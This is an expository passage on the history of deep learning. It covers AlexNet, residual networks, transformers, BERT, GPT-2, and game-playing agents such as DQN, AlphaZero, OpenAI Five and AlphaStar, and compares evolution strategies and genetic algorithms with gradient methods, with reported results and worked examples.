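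Both groups also tested their networks on an earlier version of ImageNet with about 10,000 categories. Google's network was right on its first guess for 19.2% of images, and a version of AlexNet with one extra layer was right for 32.6%. The two groups divided the images differently, but that can't explain such a large gap. AlexNet had far fewer weights and ran on only two chips, so its higher accuracy didn't come from more hardware. Unlike Google's network, AlexNet shared weights across positions, but the networks differed in many other ways, and we can't tell from this comparison which difference was responsible.

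Krizhevsky and colleagues measured the effect of several of their choices separately:

| Change | Measured effect |
|---|---|
| Rectified units in place of an older S-shaped function | A small test network reached 25% training error six times faster |
| A second graphics processor, with about twice as many units in most convolutional layers | Top-5 error fell by 1.2 points |
| Scaling each unit's output by the activity of its neighbours | Top-5 error fell by 1.2 points |
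| Random changes to the colour of training images | First-guess error fell by more than 1 point |
| Removing one of the middle layers | First-guess error rose by about 2 points |

A rectified unit outputs its total input if that is positive and zero otherwise. The function that Rumelhart and colleagues used in 1986 has a slope of y(1 − y), where y is the unit's output. This slope is never more than 0.25 and is close to zero when the output is near 0 or 1. Backpropagation multiplies the error signal by one such slope for every layer it passes. After eight layers, these slopes alone shrink the signal by a factor of at least 65,000, although large weights can partly make up for it. The slope of a rectified unit is 1 whenever its total input is positive, so it does not shrink the signal. Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote that they could not have experimented with such large networks using the older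 units.

The network had 60 million weights, and 1.2 million images were too few to train it without a tendency to overfit, or learn peculiarities of the training images that don't hold for new ones. To reduce this, the researchers trained it on random crops and mirror images. They also used dropout, which switches off a random half of the units in certain layers at each step so that no unit can depend on particular others. They reported substantial overfitting when they left out either measure.

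"ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks" reports no experiment that isolates the value of labelled data. The closest comparison is between a network with a top-5 error of 18.2% and one that first trained on all 15 million images and reached 16.6%, but the second network also had an extra layer. The benefits of labels, fast chips and rectified units also depended on one another. A large labelled collection is of little use if training on it takes years, and a large network trained on a small collection would have overfit sooner on a fast chip.

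### Residual networks

If removing a layer from AlexNet made it worse, adding layers might be expected to help. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, found that beyond a certain depth it did the opposite. They trained networks of 18 and 34 layers, with and without skip connections, and measured the first-guess error on ImageNet:

| Layers | Plain network | With skip connections |
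|---|---|---|
| 18 | 27.94% | 27.88% |
| 34 | 28.54% | 25.03% |

The deeper plain network also did worse on the training images, so overfitting was not the cause. In principle, it could have matched the shallower network by copying that network's layers and having the extra layers pass their input on unchanged. Gradient descent failed to find such a solution, even with three times as many training steps.

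A skip connection carries the input x of a few layers around them and adds it to their output F(x):

y = F(x) + x

If the layers bypassed by a skip connection work best by leaving their input x unchanged, gradient descent only has to push their weights toward zero. Otherwise they learn a correction to x, which seems to be easier than learning the whole result. The skip connections in this comparison added no weights and almost no arithmetic, so the 3.5-point improvement at 34 layers came from the connections themselves, and few changes of the period have such clear evidence.

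He and colleagues then trained a network of 152 layers for up to 600,000 steps of 256 images each. It needed 11.3 billion multiplications and additions per image, fewer than the 19.6 billion of a well-known 19-layer network from the year before. A combination of six residual networks won the 2015 contest with a top-5 error of 3.57%. But more depth did not always help. When trained on only 50,000 small images, a network of 1,202 layers made more test errors than one of 110 layers (7.93% against 6.43%), although both fitted the training images almost perfectly.

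The networks were also useful beyond the original task. When the researchers used one to replace the older network in a system for locating objects in pictures, the system's score rose from 21.2 to 27.2. Adapting the network to the new task required further training on labelled examples.

### The transformer

Most language networks before 2017 were recurrent, meaning that they read a text one word at a time and updated a running summary of it. Each update depends on the previous one, so a hundred words take a hundred consecutive steps, however many processors are available. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, a network that does not use recurrence.

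A transformer represents each word, or piece of a word, as a list of numbers, which it updates using a process called attention. From each list it computes three others, called the query, key and value. To score how relevant a second word is to the first, it multiplies the first word's query by the second word's key, entry by entry, and adds up the products. It then converts the first word's scores into weights that add up to 1, and uses them to average the values into a new representation of that word.

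Take the sentence "The dog chased the ball until it was tired". Suppose the query for "it" scores 2 with the key for "dog" and 0 with the key for "ball", and ignore the other words. The shares are e² / (e² + e⁰) = 0.88 for "dog" and 0.12 for "ball", so the new representation of "it" consists mostly of information about the dog. Nobody programs these scores. They depend on weights that the network learns by gradient descent. For a whole text at once, the calculation is:

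output = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q, K and V are tables of all the queries, keys and values, softmax turns scores into shares, and d is the number of entries in a key. Dividing by √d keeps the scores from growing so large that the slopes almost vanish. Attention alone doesn't account for word order, so the network also adds numbers that encode each word's position.

Within a layer, the calculations for all the words can run at the same time, and most of the work is multiplying large tables of numbers, which suits graphics processors. Attention also connects distant words directly, while a recurrent network has to carry information through every word in between. But the number of word pairs grows with the square of the text's length, so a text twice as long needs four times as many scores. Parallel computing speeds up reading and training, but a transformer still writes a translation one word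 at a time.

Vaswani and colleagues trained two sizes of transformer on 4.5 million pairs of English and German sentences, using one machine with eight graphics processors. They scored the translations by BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100. The smaller network, with 65 million weights, trained for 12 hours and scored 27.3. The larger one, with 213 million weights, trained for three and a half days and scored 28.4. The best earlier single system had scored 26.0 and used about six times as much computing as the smaller transformer.

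### BERT

Translation still needed millions of human-translated sentence pairs. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) pretrained a transformer on 3.3 billion words of plain text from books and Wikipedia, then fine-tuned it with labelled examples for each task. They picked 15% of the words at random, hid most of them, and trained the network to predict the originals from the words on both sides. They also trained it to judge whether one passage really followed another.

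The smaller version of BERT had 110 million weights and trained on 16 of Google's specialised AI chips. The larger had 340 million weights and trained on 64 chips. Each took four days to train. Fine-tuning for a new task then took at most an hour on far less hardware. On GLUE, a collection of tasks such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, the larger version scored 80.5, compared with 72.8 for the previous best system.

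On SQuAD, a test of finding the answer to a question in a paragraph, the best combination of BERT networks scored 93.2 and people scored 91.2. On a second version, which added questions that the paragraph did not answer, BERT scored 83.1 and people scored 89.5, so the first result did not mean that BERT read better than people. Networks can also score well by using shortcuts in a test's questions.

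Devlin and colleagues retrained the smaller network with parts of the method changed, to see which mattered. When it could use only the words to the left of each position, its SQuAD score fell from 87.9 to 77.8. Dropping the task of judging whether passages followed one another lowered the score by only 0.6 points. Larger networks did better even when labels were scarce. On a test of whether two sentences mean the same, with about 3,600 labelled examples, accuracy rose from 79.8% with a 3-layer network to 87.8% with a larger, 24-layer one. The networks had evidently learned much in pretraining that they would otherwise have had to learn from labels. Each task still needed its own labelled examples and its own adjusted copy of the network.

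### GPT-2

The closest thing in 2019 to evidence of generality came from a network that was not trained further on individual tasks. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) at OpenAI trained transformers only to predict the next word or piece of a word. The training text came from about 8 million web pages that users of the discussion site Reddit had linked to and others had rated well. The researchers reasoned that such text contains many natural examples of tasks, such as a French phrase followed by its English translation, and that a large enough network would learn to do these tasks because doing them improves its predictions.

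GPT-2, the largest of four networks, had 48 layers and 1.5 billion weights. Radford and colleagues tested it without changing its weights. They indicated the task in the input text, for example by adding "TL;DR:" after an article to get a summary. For translation and factual questions, they began the input with a few worked examples.

GPT-2 did best on tasks close to predicting text. On seven of eight standard collections of text, it predicted the words better than any earlier system, including systems trained on those collections. It also resolved 70.7% of the ambiguous pronouns in the Winograd Schema Challenge, 7 points above the previous best, where guessing between the two candidates would score about 50%. The test has only 273 questions, so chance alone could move that result by about 5 points either way. On questions about a passage, GPT-2 scored 55, compared with 89 for people. It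 matched or beat three of four earlier systems without the more than 127,000 training examples they had used. Some of its answers seemed to come from simple rules, such as answering any "who" question with a name from the passage.

Elsewhere it was barely better than chance or a trivial method:

- Its summaries of news articles scored 21.4 on a measure of overlap with human summaries. Three sentences picked at random from the article scored 21.0, and the first three scored 31.6.
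- It translated English into French slightly worse than a word-by-word dictionary substitution. From French into English it scored 11.5 BLEU, and the best system trained without translated examples scored 33.5. The researchers had tried to remove all non-English pages, so it was surprising that it could translate at all.
- It answered 4.1% of factual questions correctly, while systems that could search for documents answered 30% to 50%.

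Radford and colleagues wrote in 2019 that there were undoubtedly many practical tasks on which GPT-2 was "still no better than random". In late 2026, language models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

Copying from the training text explains little of GPT-2's success. On average, 3.2% of the eight-word sequences in the test sets also appeared in its training text. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, excluding every overlapping example lowered accuracy only from 63.2% to 62.9%.

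The differences between the four sizes were perhaps more informative than any single score:

| Weights | LAMBADA, last word right | Children's Book Test, missing noun right | Perplexity on Wikipedia articles (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 117 million | 46.0% | 87.7% | 37.5 |
| 345 million | 55.5% | 92.4% | 26.4 |
| 762 million | 60.1% | 93.5% | 22.1 |
| 1,542 million | 63.2% | 93.3% | 17.5 |
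| Best earlier system | 59.2% | 85.7% | 18.3 |

Perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing among at each point, fell with every increase in size, while accuracy on missing nouns levelled off near the top of its range. The gains on LAMBADA also shrank, from 9.5 points to 3.1, although each network had about two or three times as many weights as the one before. On factual questions, the smallest network did no better than giving the most common answer for each type of question, which is right at most 1% of the time. GPT-2 answered 5.3 times as many correctly as the smallest network. Some abilities therefore barely showed in small networks and began to appear only in the largest. Even GPT-2 had not fully fitted its training text, and its predictions were still improving with more training.

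## What had they achieved in games, and how much practice did they need?

By 2019, neural networks had beaten top professionals at Go, StarCraft II and the team game Dota 2, and leading programs at chess and shogi (Japanese chess). They learned by reinforcement learning, from rewards such as points and wins, and most played for far longer than a human lifetime.

A network can learn to act in two main ways. It can learn a value estimate, which predicts how much reward will follow from a position or an action, and then choose the action with the highest estimate. Or it can learn a policy, which assigns a probability to every possible action. Training raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected and lowers it for those that turned out worse. Many systems learn both and use the value estimate as the expected result.

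### DQN and the Atari games

In *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2015) at DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google, introduced the deep Q-network, or DQN. It learned to play games for the Atari 2600, a home console from the 1970s. The input was the last four screen images, shrunk and converted to grey. The output was a value estimate for each action the player could take. After every action, the training procedure computed a target for that estimate:

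target = reward + 0.99 × highest estimate in the next position

Suppose an action earns 1 point and the best action in the next position has an estimated value of 10. With a discount factor of 0.99, the target is 1 + 0.99 × 10 = 10.9. If the network had estimated the first action's value at 10, the error is 0.9, and gradient descent reduces it. Over many repetitions, the value of a reward spreads back to the actions that led to it.

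This can go wrong because the targets depend partly on the network's own output, so errors can compound. Mnih and colleagues took the targets from an older copy of the network, which they updated only occasionally. They also stored the last million frames of play and trained on random samples from them, since consecutive frames are too alike to be good training examples. To make the network try new actions, they had it act entirely at random at first, and later at random 10% of the time.

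DQN beat the best earlier learning methods on 43 of 49 games. On 29 games, its improvement over random play was at least 75% of a professional games tester's. In Breakout it learned to dig a tunnel through the side of a wall of bricks and send the ball behind it. It made almost no progress in Montezuma's Revenge, where a player has to do many things right before scoring. The discount factor of 0.99 per action may have contributed to this, because DQN chose 15 actions per second, so a reward 30 seconds away counted for only about 1% of its full value.

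The researchers supplied little knowledge of the games beyond the score, the number of actions and the number of lives left, but a convolutional network has some built-in assumptions about images. Liang, Machado and colleagues (2015), in *State of the Art Control of Atari Games Using Shallow Reinforcement Learning*, built similar assumptions into a simple linear method and got scores competitive with DQN's. Some of DQN's success therefore came from describing the screen well, which didn't require a deep network.

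### Go, self-play and search

Go has about 250 legal moves in a typical position, compared with about 35 in chess, so a program cannot examine every line of play. DeepMind's AlphaGo used neural networks to narrow the search. A policy network suggested promising moves, and a value network evaluated positions without playing them out to the end. The policy network first learned to predict expert moves from 30 million positions on an online Go server (Silver, 2016). AlphaGo then improved through self-play, in which a program plays against versions of itself.

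In October 2015 AlphaGo, running on 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 graphics processors, beat the European Go champion, Fan Hui, five games to none. No program had previously beaten a professional on a full-sized board without a handicap. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, four games to one.

AlphaGo Zero (2017) learned without human games, starting from random moves. Silver reported in *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* that it became superhuman after about five million games of self-play and won all 100 games against the version that had defeated Lee. People still supplied the rules, the search procedure and the fact that a Go position can be rotated or reflected without changing its value.

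AlphaZero dropped the rotations and reflections, which do not work for chess, and applied the same method to three games. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe a training cycle that runs as follows:

1. The network, which starts with random weights, takes in a position. It produces a probability for each move and a value between −1 (a certain loss) and +1 (a certain win).
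2. A tree search runs 800 simulations from that position. Each one follows moves that have high probabilities, good results so far and few previous visits. When it reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the search averages the result into the scores of the moves that led there.
3. The search counts how often it tried each move. If it tried three moves 480, 240 and 80 times, it assigns them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the program picks its move at random in those proportions.
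4. The program plays both sides in this way until the game ends. The rules give the result z, which is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.
5. Gradient descent changes the weights so that the network's value v moves toward z and its move probabilities p move toward the search's probabilities π.
6. The program uses the new weights in its next games.

The error that gradient descent reduces in step 5 is:

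error = (z − v)² − Σ π log p + a small penalty on large weights

Suppose the network gave the three moves above probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, valued the position at 0.2, and went on to win. The first term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. The second term is 0.99. It would fall to its minimum of 0.90 if the network's probabilities matched the search's.

The cycle works because a search of 800 simulations usually finds better moves than the network alone. The network learns to predict the result of the search, which makes the next search better. At the start, the network's evaluations are useless, and the only information comes from the results of finished games, which the rules determine.

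DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's specialised AI chips to generate games and 64 newer ones to train the network. AlphaZero overtook the chess program Stockfish after four hours, which would be more than two years of work for a single chip. It then played 100 games against each of three opponents, with one minute per move:

| Game | Opponent | Won | Drawn | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 |
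| Shogi | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero after three days of training | 60 | – | 40 |

Stockfish examined 70 million positions per second and AlphaZero only 80,000, so AlphaZero's advantage came from choosing better positions to examine.

### OpenAI Five

In Dota 2, two teams of five players try to destroy each other's base, with each player controlling a character called a hero. Players can see only part of the map, and a game lasts about 45 minutes. OpenAI Five made about 20,000 decisions per game, choosing each time from thousands of possible actions. The kind of tree search used in Go would be very difficult under these conditions, and OpenAI did not use it.

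In *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) trained a recurrent network with 159 million weights and used a copy of it to control each hero. The network learned by self-play, with 80% of games against its latest version and 20% against older ones. The team had also considered evolution strategies, but a gradient method showed progress first.

A win or a loss gives little information about which of 20,000 decisions mattered. The researchers therefore added extra rewards for intermediate results such as collecting resources, called shaped rewards, and found them important for success. They also wrote fixed rules for buying items and restricted the game to 17 of its 117 heroes. The network received lists of data about the game instead of images. Human players could get nearly all the same information, but only by clicking around the map.

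OpenAI Five lost to professionals at a major tournament in August 2018. On 13 April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, two games to none. OpenAI (2019) attributed the improvement to eight times as much training computation. Training used up to 1,536 graphics processors to compute gradients, in addition to the machines that played the games.

OpenAI then let the public play against OpenAI Five for four days. It won 99.4% of 7,257 games, or 99.0% if the 3,140 games its opponents abandoned are excluded. Twenty-nine teams beat it, winning 42 games between them. This is much stronger evidence of skill than the two games against OG, but it applies only to the restricted version of Dota 2.

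### AlphaStar and populations of players

StarCraft II is a war game in which each player runs an economy and an army, again with much of the map hidden. DeepMind's AlphaStar first learned to imitate human players. In December 2018 it beat two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, winning all five games against each. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) reports that these games used one map and one of the three alien races, and that AlphaStar could see all visible units without moving a camera. MaNa later beat a version that had to use a camera. That version had trained for only seven days, so its defeat doesn't show how much the wider view had helped.

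The final version used a camera, had limits on how fast it could act, and played all three races. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2019), Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues report entering it anonymously in online matches, where it ranked above 99.8% of active players. Opponents could not easily study it under these conditions, so the result does not show how well it would do against someone who could play it repeatedly and look for weaknesses.

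Human games were essential in StarCraft II. The network learned from 971,000 recordings, and imitation alone put it above 84% of players. In a smaller experiment, the full method reached a rating of 1,540, while a version without human data reached 149, below the 418 of the game's easiest built-in opponent. A player who is good with ground units will do worse when first trying aircraft, and random changes are very unlikely to produce the thousands of correct actions needed to use aircraft well. AlphaGo Zero could learn without human games partly because it could search ahead using exact rules.

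Self-play can also go in circles when strategy A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. To prevent this, DeepMind trained a league of 12 agents, each on 32 specialised chips for 44 days, and regularly saved frozen copies to use as opponents. Some agents existed only to find weaknesses in the others. The main agents played more often against opponents they tended to lose to. Under the simplest version of this rule, an opponent that wins half its games against a main agent is chosen five times as often as one that wins a tenth.

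AlphaStar was partly evolutionary. It kept a population of competing players, and in the first version new competitors branched off from existing ones, with changes to their objectives. Gradient descent still adjusted their weights. DeepMind also used a population for Capture the Flag, a team game in the shooter Quake III Arena. *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, 2018) reports that the agents saw only the screen and the game points, and won more often than strong human players. Each agent had its own internal rewards, which evolved across the population while gradient descent trained the networks.

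### How much practice did they need?

Developers reported practice in frames, games or years, so the table below converts these to years of non-stop play at human speed. Each move in a board game counts as one minute, with 80 moves in a chess game and 150 in a game of Go. Greg Brockman of OpenAI estimated that a person needs 12,000 to 20,000 hours to become a professional Dota player. The table uses the higher figure, about 2.3 years of non-stop play, as a rough standard for all the professional games.

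| Player | Play used in training | Years of non-stop play | Compared with a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, each Atari game | 38 days | 0.1 | About 460 times the tester's 2 hours |
| AlphaGo, human games only | 30 million positions | 57 | 25 times a professional |
| AlphaGo Zero | 5 million games | 1,400 | 600 times |
| AlphaZero, chess | 44 million games | 6,700 | 2,900 times |
| AlphaZero, Go | 21 million games | 6,000 | 2,600 times |
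| AlphaStar, first version, each agent | Up to 200 years | 200 | 90 times |
| AlphaStar, final version, each agent | About 1,100 years | 1,100 | 480 times |
| OpenAI Five | 45,000 years | 45,000 | 20,000 times |

The figure for the final AlphaStar is an estimate from its training speed. It processed 50,000 decisions per second for 44 days, using each decision twice, and decisions were on average 0.37 seconds apart in the game. By the same estimate, the whole league of 12 agents played for about 13,000 years.

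OpenAI Five's total of 45,000 years appears to count each game once. When OpenAI announced the system in 2018, it was playing 180 years of games a day on 256 graphics processors and 128,000 ordinary processor cores. The Register's *What does it take for an OpenAI bot to best Dota 2* (2018) put the daily figure at 900 years, counting each of the five bots separately. But some of the 45,000 years went into training a system that the researchers were still changing. They later trained a new network from scratch on the finished design, using about a fifth of the computation, and it beat the original in more than 98% of games.

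The table leaves out the positions AlphaZero examined during its searches. At 800 simulations per move, its 44 million chess games involved nearly three trillion simulations. Human players also think ahead, but they examine far fewer positions.

*Human Learning in Atari* (Tsividis, Pouncy and colleagues, 2017) measured how quickly ordinary people learn unfamiliar Atari games. People recruited online each played one of four games, knowing which keys they could use but not how the game worked. In three of the games, people reached the professional tester's level within 15 minutes. In two, they also surpassed an improved version of DQN that had practised for 920 hours. The researchers had chosen those two games because people were known to do better at them, and they counted each person's best score so far, which makes the human results look somewhat better than an average would.

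People could also already see and had years of experience with objects, while the network had to learn to see. To test whether familiar objects explained the difference, Tsividis and colleagues blurred the birds and fish in the game Frostbite so that players couldn't recognize them. First-game scores did not change significantly. Reading the instruction manual raised the average from 356 to 1,848. The researchers concluded that people quickly work out how a game's objects behave and use that to plan, although the experiment doesn't directly show how the players were thinking.

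The first big advance took more practice, but later systems needed much less. Agent57, which DeepMind introduced in 2020, beat the human standard on all 57 games in a widely used Atari collection, but needed nearly 80 billion frames, or about 42 years of play at the console's 60 frames per second. Synced (2022) reports that its successor, MEME, did the same with 390 million frames, or about 75 days. In 2023, BBF reached a better-than-human average after two hours of play, the same amount of practice the human tester had, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. A high average can still hide poor results on some games.

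Written instructions helped machines too. Agent57 had needed 80 billion frames to master a skiing game. The Decoder describes a system from Carnegie Mellon University, Ariel University and Microsoft Research that used the game's manual and needed as few as 13 million frames, about two and a half days of play. Neural networks therefore did not inherently need enormous amounts of practice, at least for Atari games.

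### One algorithm, many networks

The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) calls AlphaZero the first program to show that a game player could be both general and strong. This is true of its learning algorithm. The same network design worked for chess, shogi and Go, and the only setting DeepMind adjusted was the amount of random exploration. DQN had already shown similar generality. Mnih and colleagues chose its settings by trying them on five games, then used them unchanged on the other 44.

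The trained networks were much less general. DeepMind trained a separate DQN for every Atari game and a separate AlphaZero for each board game. AlphaZero's chess network could not accept a shogi position as input, because the board and pieces are different. AlphaStar had a different main agent for each race. General intelligence includes learning unfamiliar tasks, and these systems could do that only by training a new network, in most cases with another huge amount of practice. They all learned in games that a computer could run quickly and score automatically. OpenAI acknowledged that gathering so much experience outside a simulation can be impractical, although a network it trained in simulation had turned a block with a real robotic hand.

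OpenAI Five showed some ability to go beyond its training. It had only played in teams of its own copies, but it could play alongside people without further training. It had more difficulty with new heroes. After several weeks of training with up to 25 heroes, it played the added ones at about the level of the top 5% of human players, but it was not improving fast enough to reach professional standard with them before the match with OG.

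## Could evolution train deep networks as well as gradient descent?

Gradient descent trained the networks that beat champions at Go and Dota 2. Evolution had already trained much smaller networks to play games. In *Evolving an Expert Checkers Playing Program without Using Human Expertise*, Chellapilla and Fogel described a checkers program, later known as Blondie24, whose network had 5,046 weights. The program looked a few moves ahead and used the network to score the resulting positions.

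The algorithm started with 15 random networks. In each generation, every network produced one mutated child, and all 30 played checkers against one another. A network gained one point for a win and lost two for a loss. The 15 networks with the most points became the next parents. The only feedback was each network's total from about ten games, so the algorithm had no information about which games a network had won or which moves had been good.

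After six months and 840 generations, the researchers entered the best network's moves in 165 games against people on a gaming website. The network earned a rating of about 2046, one class below master and better than 99.6% of the site's registered players. The leading checkers program, Chinook, was rated 2814.

Chellapilla and Fogel tested whether the network contributed anything beyond the look-ahead by matching it against a program that looked equally far ahead but only counted pieces. The network won 10 of 14 games and lost one. When both had the same computing time, the simpler program could look further ahead, and the network won 8 games and lost 2, too few to be conclusive. Evolution had evidently put some useful knowledge of checkers into the weights. It took about 126,000 games, and the researchers had supplied the search procedure and fed the piece count directly to the output.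 Networks that play Atari games from screen images have millions of weights, and many researchers assumed that evolution would fail at that size.

### Estimating a slope from scores

*Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (Salimans, Ho and colleagues, 2017) reports an OpenAI test of a method that keeps only one set of weights, θ. The method tests many randomly changed copies of θ and moves θ toward the changes that scored well. A short derivation gives the size of each move.

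Let F(θ) be the total reward that a network with weights θ earns in one episode, meaning one complete attempt at the task. F may have no useful slope, because a tiny change in the weights might change nothing, or might change one button press and with it the rest of the game. The researchers therefore maximised the average score of a cloud of networks around θ:

J(θ) = average of F(θ + σε)

Here ε is a list of random numbers, one per weight, drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and σ sets the size of the cloud. J is smooth even where F jumps, because moving θ slightly only makes some networks a little more likely to be drawn and others a little less. The probability of drawing a particular network z is proportional to e^(−(z − θ)²/2σ²). As θ moves, this probability changes at a relative rate of (z − θ)/σ², which is the same as ε/σ. The network's contribution to the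 average changes at that rate too, so:

slope of J = average of F(θ + σε) × ε / σ

With n random copies to estimate the average and a step size α, the update is:

change in θ = α × (1/nσ) × (F₁ε₁ + F₂ε₂ + … + Fₙεₙ)

The only thing this needs from the task is a score for each copy.

The earlier example, F(x) = −(x − 3)², has a single weight. Suppose x starts at 0, σ is 0.1, and the two random draws are +1 and −1. The copies at 0.1 and −0.1 score −8.41 and −9.61, so the estimated slope is (−8.41 + 9.61) / (2 × 0.1) = 6, which is the true slope. Salimans and colleagues always tested changes in opposite pairs like this, which reduces the noise but doesn't remove it. Draws of +2 and −2 would have given an estimate of 24, and draws of +0.5 and −0.5 an estimate of 1.5, but the average over many pairs is 6.

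The noise gets worse with more weights, and in theory the number of steps needed can grow in proportion to the number of weights. Salimans and colleagues replied that the number of steps depends on how hard the problem is. Giving a model every input twice, for example, doubles the number of weights but makes the problem no harder. In practice, they got slightly better Atari results with the larger of two networks.

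Reinforcement learning is also a task where gradient methods lose much of their usual advantage. Backpropagation can't work back through a game whose inner workings are unknown, so gradient methods add randomness to the player's actions and estimate from the results which actions to make more likely. That estimate is noisy too, and the noise grows with the number of actions in an episode because each is a separate random choice. Evolution strategies make their random choice once, before the episode begins. Gradient methods usually reduce the noise by discounting later rewards, as DQN did, but evolution strategies don't need to. In the game Pong, they learned about equally fast whether the network chose a new action every frame or every fourth frame.

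### One number per machine

When many machines train one network by gradient descent, they normally have to exchange a slope for every weight. With evolution strategies, each machine can send the others only the score of the random change it tried, which is one number instead of millions. Computers generate random numbers by a fixed procedure from a starting number called a seed, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. A machine that has the others' seeds can therefore reconstruct their changes and use the scores to calculate the new weights itself.

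Salimans and colleagues used evolution to train a simulated humanoid to walk. Reaching a score of 6,000, the usual standard for success, took about 11 hours on one machine with 18 processor cores, roughly as long as gradient methods, and under 10 minutes on 1,440 cores. The first run used about 200 core-hours and the second about 240. Some of the humanoids walked sideways or backwards, which the researchers never saw with TRPO, a gradient method for reinforcement learning.

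"Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning" compared evolution strategies on 51 Atari games with A3C, a gradient method from DeepMind that plays several copies of a game at once. Evolution strategies scored better on 23 games and worse on 28. They took an hour per game on 720 cores, while the published A3C results took a day. The total computation was about the same, because evolution strategies use no backward pass. Scores differed greatly on some games, such as Kangaroo, where evolution strategies scored 11,200 and A3C 106, and Breakout, where evolution strategies scored 9.5 and A3C 552.

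Evolution strategies needed more practice, but they made up for it by using less computation per frame. Salimans and colleagues reported that evolution strategies matched A3C on most games with 3 to 10 times as much data. That seems slightly generous, since in the 51-game comparison evolution strategies used about three times as much data as A3C and still did worse on more than half the games. On six simulated-robot tasks, they needed between 0.3 and 7.9 times as much practice as TRPO to reach its final performance.

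The researchers also found evolution strategies brittle without certain changes to the network. In some Atari games, randomly altered copies of the network tended to press the same button whatever was on the screen, so their scores gave little to learn from. The researchers fixed this by using a set of reference images to rescale the signals inside the network, which made it more sensitive to small differences in the picture.

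Walking turned out to be a poor test of whether a method can train deep networks, because it doesn't require one. Researchers had described the humanoid as one of the hardest control tasks that reinforcement learning could solve, but Mania, Guy and Recht (2018), in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, solved it without hidden layers. Their controller multiplied the humanoid's measurements by a single table of weights to get the force at each joint. They trained it with a simplified version of the same update, which they called random search even though each step builds on the last. On one machine with 48 cores, half of 100 runs reached 6,000 points within 21 minutes. They estimated that their method needed at most a fifteenth of the computing that Salimans and colleagues had used. Some of their controllers averaged over 11,500 points.

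### A genetic algorithm with four million weights

Such, Madhavan and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Neuroevolution*, tested a plain genetic algorithm at the ride-hailing company Uber. Their Atari network followed DQN's design and had more than four million weights. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Create about 1,000 networks with random weights.
2. Let each play one episode, and use its score as its fitness.
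3. Keep the best 20 as parents and discard the rest, which is called truncation selection.
4. To make each child, pick one of the 20 at random and add a small random number from a bell curve to every weight.
5. Let the top ten networks play 30 more episodes each, and copy the best of them unchanged into the next generation.
6. Repeat from step 2.

The method uses no crossover and does not estimate a gradient. Every network descends from a random starting point through a series of random mutations, so a list of the random seeds used is enough to rebuild it. The researchers could therefore store four million weights in a few thousand bytes, although this works only for networks evolved in this way.

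They compared the results with published scores on 13 games. They also ran a random search, which creates networks as in step 1 and keeps the best one. Higher scores are better, including in Skiing, where scores are negative.

| Game | DQN | A3C | Evolution strategies | Random search | Genetic algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amidar | 978 | 264 | 112 | 143 | 263 |
| Assault | 4,280 | 5,475 | 1,674 | 649 | 714 |
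| Asterix | 4,359 | 22,140 | 1,440 | 1,197 | 1,850 |
| Asteroids | 1,365 | 4,475 | 1,562 | 1,307 | 1,661 |
| Atlantis | 279,987 | 911,091 | 1,267,410 | 26,371 | 76,273 |
| Enduro | 729 | −82 | 95 | 36 | 60 |
| Frostbite | 797 | 191 | 370 | 1,164 | 4,536 |
| Gravitar | 473 | 304 | 805 | 431 | 476 |
| Kangaroo | 7,259 | 94 | 11,200 | 1,099 | 3,790 |
| Seaquest | 5,861 | 2,355 | 1,390 | 503 | 798 |
| Skiing | −13,062 | −10,911 | −15,443 | −7,679 | −6,502 |
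| Venture | 163 | 23 | 760 | 488 | 969 |
| Zaxxon | 5,363 | 24,622 | 6,380 | 2,538 | 6,180 |

Excluding random search, A3C was best on four games and each of the other methods on three. The genetic algorithm took about an hour on 720 cores, or four hours on one powerful desktop computer. DQN took seven to ten days, and A3C took about four days.

Those counts make the methods look more evenly matched than they were. In Asterix and Seaquest, the genetic algorithm scored less than a seventh of the best result. When Such and colleagues let it run six times longer, its scores rose in all 13 games, but only to 2,255 in Asterix and 850 in Seaquest.

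The comparison was also uneven. The genetic algorithm saw a billion frames of each game and DQN only 200 million. For A3C, Such and colleagues list a billion frames, while Salimans and colleagues give 320 million. A3C was scored on games that began at positions taken from human play, and the other methods on games with ordinary starts. All the methods were plain versions. Much stronger forms of DQN already existed, but researchers had also improved genetic algorithms in many ways. Nine of the 13 games were chosen because evolution strategies had done especially well or badly on them. Such and colleagues called the comparison preliminary, but it does show that a genetic algorithm can make progress in training a network with four million weights.

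### What random search showed about Atari

The genetic algorithm beat random search on all 13 games with about the same amount of play, and the difference was statistically significant on nine. Selection and inheritance therefore helped, beyond the benefit of simply trying a huge number of networks.

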